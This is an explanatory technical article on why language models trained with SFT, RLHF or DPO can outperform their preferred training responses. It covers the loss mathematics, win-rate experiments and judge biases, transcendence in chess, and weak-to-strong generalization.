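# Why fine-tuned language models can exceed the quality of their preferred training responses

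## How supervised fine-tuning and preference training work

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train it in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it trains on example responses to prompts. In preference training, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred. Researchers have found models that write better than the preferred responses they trained on, even though those are the best examples in their fine-tuning data, and have offered several explanations.

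The expectation that a model won't exceed the quality of its training responses comes from the mathematics of supervised fine-tuning, where it is reasonable. It doesn't carry over to preference training, which has a different ideal end point.

### Pretraining and the base model

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, or fragments such as "learn" and "-ing". Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ of $m$ tokens gives the probability of the whole response:

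$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$-th. A model is therefore a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, and two samples from it will often differ. Its quality on that prompt means the average quality of its samples. An excellent response may sit in the distribution at a probability so low that a thousand samples never turn it up.

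Pretraining produces the base model by adjusting the network's weights to minimise the average negative log probability of each next token. Meta pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens of documents, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar, while Tülu 3 adds only Bush's dates in office and stops.

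People of every skill level wrote the pretraining data, and the base model reproduces that mixture. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that a coding assistant should know common programming mistakes but write like the rare good programmers in its data. Likewise, a model should not assert a misconception in half of its answers on a subject because half of all people believe it. Fine-tuning therefore has to shift probability from some of the outputs the base model can produce to others.

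### The SFT loss and the ceiling on imitation

SFT needs prompts with one response each, from a person or from another model. Call that writer the generator, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator answers $x$ with $y$. The model in training, the student, has weights $\theta$ and minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

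where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the generator's responses. The loss is low when the student gives the training responses high probability.

To see which student has the lowest loss of all, Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, splits it into two parts. For any one prompt,

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

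The first part, the entropy $H(q)$, measures how varied the generator's responses are, and training the student cannot change it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_y q \log (q/\pi_\theta)$, measures how far the student's distribution is from the generator's. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal solution of SFT is therefore an exact copy of the generator, $\pi_\theta = q$.

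The ideal student reproduces the generator's mistakes as often as the generator makes them, so if the generator answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the student does too. The student's average score therefore equals the generator's under any scoring of responses, which is why one expects imitation to stop at the quality of its examples. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT as fitting the frequencies of the demonstrations rather than picking out the correct ones. The KL term penalizes the student for dropping bad examples, because the ratio $q/\pi_\theta$ and the loss grow without bound as the student's probability for a response the generator writes falls towards zero. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) reaches the same conclusion at the level of tokens, since SFT gives every token in the training responses the same positive credit, as though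 each were a gold standard.

This argument applies to the exact minimum of the loss, with unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent $q$. Zeng and colleagues note that exact minimisation isn't possible for model classes of this kind, and that they know of no studies on how the remaining error affects performance. A real student starts from a base model, trains on a limited set of responses and stops short of the minimum, so it will differ from the generator. We can't tell from this argument whether that difference makes its responses worse or better.

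### Preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Papers often call the preferred response "chosen".

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the classic arrangement, in which a human annotator reads two candidate answers from a language model and picks one. A widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two model responses and a human's choice between them. Such labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a model often takes the annotator's place. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) takes prompts and responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset and uses PairRM, a model for comparing responses, to choose the preferred ones. *OffSeeker* (2026), which concerns research agents, uses numerical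 scores instead. It samples several attempts at each task from the model after supervised fine-tuning, scores them, and pairs each of the top two with each of the bottom two, which gives four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total after filtering.

A rule can also label the pairs without a judge. For example, one can give each prompt to a large model and a small one and always mark the large model's response as preferred. This will mislabel some pairs, but the preferred responses will be better on average wherever the larger model writes better.

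The responses don't have to come from the student. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) notes that teacher models now often write or filter preference data. Both responses in a pair may therefore be better than the student's own, or both may be worse.

Whoever or whatever supplies the label, it records an order and nothing else. Two superb responses and two poor ones can carry exactly the same label. The usual statistical treatment, the Bradley–Terry model, supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that

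$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between two rewards into a preference probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability, as Rafailov and colleagues prove. The pairs therefore carry information about the quality gap between two responses, but not about how good the preferred one is in absolute terms or whether it is the best available.

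### The regularised objective and its solution

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward function to the pairs and then train the student to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the student's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of SFT. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the student could drift toward text on which the reward function is unreliable, or settle on one high-scoring response and repeat it.

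This objective has an exact solution for any reward function:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \,\big/\, Z(x)$$

In the optimal distribution, each response's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward and divided by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Fan proves that no other distribution does as well, provided that rewards have an upper bound and the student only produces responses that have nonzero probability under the reference model.

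Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. The dataset contains only one pair, in which B is preferred to A, so C never appears in it. Assume for now that the reward function scores all three correctly.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rejected) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B (preferred) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
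| C (not in the data) | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |

An ideal SFT student with B as its only example would score exactly 1. The regularised solution scores higher at both settings of $\beta$ because it moves probability past B to C. The preferred response $y_w$ is used only to help estimate the reward function. It does not appear in the formula, so nothing there makes it an upper limit.

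The reference model and the reward function do limit the solution. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, and a very improbable one needs a large reward, relative to $\beta$, to become common. C gains in the table only because we assumed that the reward function gives it a high value. A function fitted to one comparison of A with B could equally overrate a terrible fourth response, which the same formula would then promote. A student can therefore exceed its preferred responses under this formula, but nothing in the formula ensures that a reward learned from worse responses is right about better ones.

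### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same solution without a separate reward function. Their starting point is to turn the solution around and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference of rewards, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference. Substituting the student for $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

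$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, g_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, g_\theta(y_l) \big) \Big]$$

Here $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of a response, which measures how much more probable the response is under the trained model than under the reference model. Each log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ acts as an implicit reward. The loss falls as the preferred response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected one's.

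To update on one pair, the training program computes the log-probability of both responses under the student and under the reference model. It then changes the weights in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, scaling the step by $\sigma$ of the rejected response's implicit reward minus the preferred one's. The two models are identical at the start, so both log-ratios are zero and the scaling factor is $\sigma(0)$, or 0.5. Suppose that some steps later the preferred response's log-probability has risen from −40 to −38 and the rejected one's has fallen from −35 to −38. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit rewards differ by 0.5, so the scaling factor drops to $\sigma(-0.5)$, or about 0.38. The steps are larger for pairs that the student still orders wrongly, and almost zero for pairs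 it orders correctly by a wide margin.

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 10 for the implicit rewards to differ by 1, but when $\beta$ is 0.5, a difference of 2 is enough. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the student move further from the reference model before a pair stops contributing much. The reference model is the SFT model that wrote the responses, if there is one. Otherwise, Rafailov and colleagues make one by SFT on the preferred responses alone, so DPO starts from a model already trained to imitate them.

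Lambert calls losses of this type contrastive because they come from comparing examples, not from each example separately. The DPO loss can therefore fall even when the student becomes less likely to write the preferred response. If the preferred response's log-probability dropped from −40 to −42 while the rejected one's dropped from −35 to −40, the DPO loss would be lower than at the start, but the SFT loss on the preferred response would be higher.

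The DPO loss also does not determine what happens to responses outside the preference pairs. Zeng and colleagues give a toy case with three responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a single pair that prefers the first to the second. Driving the second response's probability to zero minimises the loss, and the freed probability can go in any proportion to the first response or to the third, which does not appear in the data. The regularised objective would have kept the third at zero. They therefore warn against using DPO where the pairs cover few of the possible responses. In a real network, where the probability goes depends on the shared weights, because a training step that raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$ also changes the probabilities of many other responses that share features with them. The resulting implicit reward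 depends on what separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. If one generator wrote every preferred response and another wrote every rejected one, that may be little more than the difference between the two generators.

### Offline and on-policy training

Standard DPO is offline: it uses preference pairs that exist before training begins, without sampling new responses from the student during training. In on-policy training, which RLHF usually uses, the program repeatedly samples responses from the current student, has a reward function or judge score them, and updates the student on the result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, distinguish who wrote the responses from whether the dataset stays fixed. An intermediate approach, used in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is to sample a batch of responses from the model before training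 and then keep that batch fixed. The training is still offline, and the responses, which initially match what the student would write, become out of date as its weights change.

On-policy training has an obvious way to exceed the quality of its dataset. Whenever the student samples a response better than anything in the data, and the reward function scores it highly, training makes that response more probable. Zeng and colleagues credit RLHF with leading models to responses beyond the SFT data in roughly this way. Offline training lacks this step, so a student that ends up better than its preferred responses has done so without any better example in its fine-tuning data and without a score for anything it wrote during training.

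## What it means to exceed the preferred responses, and how it was observed

Researchers who describe a model as better than the responses it trained on can mean three different things:

- (a) On held-out prompts, which the student did not see in training, its answers beat the preferred responses.
- (b) The student scores above the generator.
- (c) Training on responses no better than the student's own still improves it.

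Claims (a) and (b) concern where the student ends up, while (c) concerns what the training did to it. Suppose that a generator's responses average 50 points on some test, and that the preferred ones average 56 because annotators tended to pick the better response in each pair. Comparing average scores, a student could then end up in any of these positions:

| Student before | Student after | (a) Above the preferred responses | (b) Above the generator | (c) Improved by responses no better than its own |
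|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 53 | no | yes | no |
| 45 | 60 | yes | yes | no |
| 70 | 66 | yes | yes | no |
| 70 | 74 | yes | yes | yes |

The student that fell from 70 to 66 got worse in training, yet (a) and (b) hold for it because it was ahead from the start. (b) can be trivial because a strong new model that trains on text from a weak old one will usually score above the generator whether or not the training helped. We therefore learn little from (a) or (b) without a score for the student before preference training.

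How much harder (a) is than (b) depends on how the pairs were made. If one generator produced both responses, the preferred one was selected over the other, so beating it takes more than beating the generator's average. If a rule marks every response from the larger of two models as preferred, the preferred responses are ordinary samples from that model, and (a) and (b) are nearly the same. Claim (c) is the hardest to reconcile with imitation, because the student has no responses better than its own to imitate. The delta learning experiments, described in a later section, test it directly.

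### DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data

The best-known evidence for (a) comes from the original DPO experiments. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a base model with 2.8 billion weights, on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) dialogue dataset. They describe the model that generated the responses only as a large, unknown language model. *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm* (Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpfulness dialogues came from models with 52 billion weights, about 19 times the size of Pythia-2.8B.

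After training the student with SFT on the preferred responses and DPO on the pairs, Rafailov and colleagues sampled its answers to test prompts with a single human turn. They asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with the annotators' preferred response to the same prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the student's answer, so a rate above 50% supports claim (a).

They repeated this at several sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how random the sampling is: at 0 the model always takes its most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities as they stand. They also ran the same comparison for other methods:

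- the base model, with two example dialogues in its prompt
- the SFT model, without DPO
- best of 128, which draws 128 answers from the SFT model for every prompt and keeps the one that a reward function learned from the pairs scores highest

DPO was the only computationally efficient method to beat the preferred responses. The SFT model did not, although it had trained on every one of them. At each method's best temperature, DPO did as well as best of 128 or better while generating one answer per prompt instead of 128. Its lead over the preferred responses was fairly stable across temperatures. The DPO model performed best fairly early in training and slightly worse later, and Rafailov and colleagues ask whether it had begun to over-optimise its implicit reward.

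The experiment supports (a). Claim (b) probably follows, since the preferred responses should on average be at least as good as the generator's ordinary output. The experiment doesn't test (c), because the preferred responses were better than what the student could write before DPO, unlike in the example where the student fell from 70 to 66.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the experiment with the same base model and dataset, and with GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0.75, DPO and both versions of their own method won at least half of the comparisons with the preferred responses. This agrees with the original finding, though a method that won exactly half would only have matched the preferred responses.

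Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, used the same model and data with a more careful judging procedure. They randomised which response GPT-4o saw first, in case it favoured a position, and capped answers at 256 tokens. They aimed to rank training methods, and both versions of their method, EXPO, beat the preferred responses more often than DPO did. We can't tell from the ranking alone which methods had a win rate above 50%.

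Shashidhar and colleagues also reran the DPO code on HH with Pythia-2.8B and considered their results consistent with the original. However, they define the win rate as the share of test prompts on which the model can tell the preferred response from the rejected one. A model can rank two responses correctly without being able to write anything as good as either, so their result is not evidence for or against (a).

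### Summaries and human annotators

Models had already beaten human writing on a narrower task in 2020. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a summariser that OpenAI trained with RLHF on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Its summaries significantly outperformed both the human-written reference summaries and those of much larger models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. This comparison differs from (a) because the human references were not the preferred responses in preference pairs. The project also used reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that a fixed dataset is enough.

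Rafailov and colleagues observed the effect in offline training. They started with an SFT model trained on human-written summaries and trained it with DPO on the preference data from the OpenAI project. GPT-4 rated the DPO model's summaries better than the human references on about 61% of test posts at temperature 0, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Further SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve the results, which matches the dialogue result.

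The DPO model's advantage over human-written summaries of Reddit posts did not carry over to news. When Rafailov and colleagues gave the same model articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its win rate against the human references fell to 36% at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25. PPO's win rates were 26% and 23%.

A win rate close to 50% is weak evidence either way. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports that its model had a win rate of 51.0% (±5 points) over human summaries after fine-tuning on summaries that a model had improved using written human feedback. It concludes that the fine-tuned model's summaries and the human ones are on a par.

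Meta's developers found something similar while building a chatbot. According to *Llama 2* (2023), they collected 27,540 handwritten examples for SFT and compared 180 human answers with samples from the resulting model. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human ones. They concluded that annotators' time was better spent choosing between responses than writing them. This informal check used a small sample and found only rough equality with the SFT examples, so it falls short of all three claims.

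According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), Meta attributes the later gains from preference training to annotators' ability to recognise responses that are better than any they could write themselves. Preferred responses can therefore be above the annotators' own level, so a model can outperform the annotators without exceeding the preferred responses.

### How high the bar is

The phrase "preferred response" suggests something exceptional, but it usually means the better of two attempts. Suppose that the quality of a generator's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Draw two responses and always keep the better one. The average of the responses kept is

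$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X_1, X_2)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

so the preferred responses average only 0.56 standard deviations above the generator's mean.

A student that always writes at the same quality, better than a fraction $F$ of the generator's responses, beats the preferred response only if it beats both draws, which happens with probability $F^2$. This probability exceeds one half when $F$ exceeds $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. A student that is consistently above the generator's 71st percentile therefore satisfies (a), even if it never writes anything close to the generator's best responses.

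Annotators also make mistakes, which further lowers the average quality of the preferred responses. If they pick the better response 70% of the time however large the gap is, the average becomes $(0.7 - 0.3) \times 0.56$, or about 0.23. This flat error rate is probably too pessimistic, because close pairs are harder to judge than lopsided ones. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed with each other more often when the two responses were more distinct. Meta's helpfulness reward model likewise matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of the pairs marked "significantly better", but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

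One can allow for this by assuming that annotators perceive each gap with a normally distributed error, large enough that they are right 70% of the time overall. They are then rarely wrong when the gap is wide, and the average is 0.33.

| Annotators' choices | Average of the preferred responses | Percentile a steady student must pass | Win rate of an exact copy of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
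| Always right | 0.56 | 71st | 33% |
| Right 70% of the time, with most errors on close pairs | 0.33 | 63rd | 41% |
| Right 70% of the time, whatever the gap | 0.23 | 60th | 43% |

The last column gives a sense of scale. A student that reproduced the generator would win a third of comparisons against perfectly chosen responses, because each of three draws is equally likely to be the best. With noisy labels, it would win over 40%. An ideal SFT student trained only on the preferred responses would reproduce their distribution and win exactly half.

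An accuracy of 70% is plausible. In one comparison of summaries run by Rafailov and colleagues, two human judges agreed 65% of the time. Two judges would agree about that often if each independently picked the better summary 77% of the time, regardless of the gap in quality.

Some of the HH responses are harder to exceed. Shashidhar and colleagues note that part of the helpfulness data came from rejection sampling, in which an early preference model picked the best of several attempts, mostly 16, before any annotator saw the result. If that model ranked perfectly, the best of 16 attempts would average 1.77 standard deviations above the generator's ordinary output. The calculation for two draws still applies, but to a much better set of candidates.

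The calculation is simpler for the human reference summaries because they weren't selected as the better of two. If summary quality can be put on one scale, a fine-tuned model whose summaries are consistent in quality and win 61% of comparisons against them is at the 61st percentile of the references. That makes it better than the typical writer, but still far below the best ones.

### What else could produce a high win rate

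A win rate depends on what the judge rewards as well as on the quality of the responses. Hu and colleagues point out that the original HH experiment tested only helpfulness, whereas annotators had chosen some of the preferred responses for being harmless. *Llama 2* lists 122,387 helpfulness comparisons and 43,966 harmlessness comparisons in the dataset, so about a quarter concern harmlessness. An annotator may have preferred a polite refusal to a detailed and dangerous answer, and a judge who looks only for helpfulness could then favor the student for giving the dangerous answer. This is one reason Hu and colleagues asked their judge about both helpfulness and harmlessness.

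Length is the best-documented bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 liked longer and more repetitive summaries more than people did when they simply asked it which summary was better. They therefore tried a second instruction that also asked which was more concise, and had people judge the same kinds of comparison. Each row below gives the win rate of one method against PPO at temperature 0:

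| Method | GPT-4, simple instruction | GPT-4, instruction mentioning concision | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| SFT, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as often as people agreed with each other, but a small change in its instruction took DPO from losing to winning. A win rate of 53% from a single instruction is therefore weak evidence for (a). GPT-4's bias worked against DPO here, as DPO did best with the human judges. However, the check covered only summaries, and the bias could differ in size or direction for dialogue.

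Length can inflate or deflate a win rate, depending on whose responses are longer. In the OpenAI project, labelers scored news summaries from 1 to 7 and rated the model's nearly as high as the human references. OpenAI reports that, after controlling for length, summaries from its 6.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the references.

Hu and colleagues provide a more recent comparison using AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo both writes the baseline answers and acts as the judge. They trained Llama-3-Base-8B, a newer and larger student, and reported win rates before and after a statistical adjustment for length:

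| Method | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| EXPO (regression version) | 14.64% | 20.32% |

The adjustment increased DPO's lead over SFT from 8.3 points to 12.7, so longer answers don't explain DPO's gain in this experiment. But it also opened a 3.6-point gap between two methods that had been tied, which is enough to change the conclusion of many comparisons. These win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo rather than the preferred responses, so they are evidence about the judge's bias, not about (a).

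In the HH comparison, GPT-4 judged the DPO student and the SFT model against the same responses, and only the DPO student won more than 50% of the time. Length bias could explain this difference if DPO made the answers longer. Annotators may have favoured longer responses, in which case training on their preferences would have made the student's answers longer and so raised its win rate with GPT-4.

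Another experiment by Rafailov and colleagues did not use a language model as judge. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and used a sentiment classifier both to label the pairs and to score the trained model's output. The DPO model scored higher than a model trained by SFT on the preferred reviews, and DPO had the highest score of any method for a given distance from the reference model. Since the classifier's score defined quality, a judge's unstated preference for length or style could not have produced the difference. However, tone is a much simpler property than helpfulness, and the comparison was with an SFT model rather than with the preferred reviews themselves.

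A student can also win by being consistent. Each preferred response is a single sample, including any mistakes the generator made in it, and a win rate ignores the size of each win. If the preferred responses score 10 on 45% of prompts and 2 on the rest, a student that always scores 3 wins 55% of the comparisons, even though its average is 3 and theirs is 5.6. The effect is tiny for the normal distribution used earlier, which is much less lopsided, but real prompts with right and wrong answers can produce it.

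Temperature also matters, because sampling at a low temperature removes many random errors without changing the weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that at high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as the untuned base model's. But in the HH experiment, the temperature was also chosen to suit the SFT model, which still did not beat the preferred responses, so careful sampling alone can't explain DPO's result.

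The remaining concern is the generator's age, since Anthropic released the HH data in 2022 and models have improved a great deal since then. The generator's age did little to help the student in the original experiment, which was far smaller than the generator and lost to the preferred responses both as a prompted base model and after SFT. A current model might beat those responses before training on any preference pairs, so a repetition with such a student would need to report its win rate both before and after DPO.

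## When imitation alone surpasses its examples

In theory, an ideal SFT student that samples from its learned distribution only matches its generator, but a student could do better in two ways. It can always give its most probable answer instead of sampling. A real student also copies the generator imperfectly, and may learn more of its correct answers than of its mistakes. Researchers have found students that exceeded their training data in each of these ways, without any rejected responses.

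### Errors that cancel

Suppose that three judges answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

So the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single judge. An SFT student that trains on all their answers learns what share of the judges gave each answer. If two said yes and one said no, it gives "yes" a probability of two thirds. When it samples at temperature 1, it is right 60% of the time, like each judge. At temperature 0 it always gives the majority's answer, so it is right 64.8% of the time. With 25 such judges, its accuracy at temperature 0 would be about 85%.

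The gain disappears if the judges all make the same mistakes, because the majority is then wrong whenever one judge is. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) work out the general case in *Transcendence*, their term for a student model scoring higher on average than the best of the experts who wrote its data. If every expert contributes equally on every kind of question, an ideal student at temperature 1 scores the average of the experts, which can't exceed the best one. The researchers prove that a low enough temperature produces transcendence exactly when the most probable answer scores better than the best expert.

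A student can surpass its examples even when they all come from a single generator. If the generator is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are random slips, the correct answer is the most probable one for every question, so an ideal student at temperature 0 gets everything right. If the generator instead always gives the same wrong answer to the same 30% of questions, its average score is the same, but lowering the student's temperature doesn't help. In the first case, the generator could have made the same gain by lowering its own temperature, so the student surpasses the examples but not what the generator could have written.

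### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They drew on about a billion human games from the website Lichess and trained three models, each only on games between players rated up to a limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and learned to continue the written record of a game. The records contained moves and results but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board, so the models had to learn even which moves were legal from text.

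Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above every player in their data, although another passage in the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. These two models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

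To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each possible move. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average estimate from 37.8% to just under 40%. The improvement was uneven and exceeded 5 percentage points in some positions. This fits their account, in which weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a decisive moment, and different players blunder in different ways. Each blunder is then less probable than the good move, so a low temperature removes it.

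They suspect that the third model failed because its data was less diverse. In positions common enough to measure, players rated up to 1000 varied their moves the most and players rated up to 1500 the least. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The hypothesis rests on only three datasets, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Another possible explanation is that 1500 is roughly the limit for a small model playing without a board, since both successful models ended up near that rating.

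Zhang and colleagues stress that this kind of gain consists of removing errors, and is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Specialists and shared misconceptions

The correct answer can be the most common one even when most experts are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places, so it could not have learned the facts in pretraining. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had the right answer for only 20% of the facts and a random wrong answer for the rest. The fine-tuned model was right more than 80% of the time at temperature 0, but only about as often as a single expert at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, while the other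 80 were split among many wrong ones.

Real non-experts often share their misconceptions, and then the most common answer can be wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a student can still exceed its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose that a lawyer is right 90% of the time about law and 30% about cryptography, and a cryptographer the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both questions, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the training answers in their own field, the share of correct answers in both fields is

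$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

A student that copies this mixture exactly scores 78%, even at temperature 1. The proof that low temperature is necessary doesn't apply, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every question. In the simulations, students learning from experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts came close to perfect accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept to their specialities.

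Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer because each required facts from two experts. Their student, a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights, answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule, and more than 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. This gain differs in kind from the gain from voting, and it is much smaller unless the model reasons in writing.

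All of these gains require variety in the data. A fine-tuning set written by one language model has less variety, since any error the model tends to make will recur across its responses. Errors also cancel best when answers are short. Many players choose between the same few moves in a common position, but two good explanations of the same subject may have almost no sentences in common. Picking the most probable token at each point is not the same as taking a vote among complete responses.

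### A strong student with a weak teacher

A student can also do better than its generator because it already has more ability, and training on the generator's answers doesn't destroy that ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in a large experiment at OpenAI, described in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted a way to study how humans might supervise models more capable than themselves, so they had small models supervise large ones.

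They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a large base model on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels and treated the result as its ceiling. Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the weakly supervised student gets from the weak model's score towards the ceiling:

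$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 85%, the PGR is 10/25, or 0.4. A PGR of 0 means that the student only matched the weak model, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

The large models were base models from the GPT-4 family. Almost every student outperformed its weak supervisor, but by very different margins:

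| Task | Typical PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, and above 40% in some cases where the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot response people preferred | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

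Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess. The third task, reward modelling, had the weakest results. It is the closest of the three to preference training, but the student still only had to judge responses, not write them.

These results support the claim that a student can score above its generator, but PGR does not compare the student's performance before and after training. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also gave base models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so these models already had much of the ability before fine-tuning.

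### Why the student leaves out some mistakes

Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, the ceiling on imitation would apply here too, and PGR would be zero. Their students had already copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

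Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes, despite having more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues built on this by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term helped less, or did harm, when the two models were close in size.

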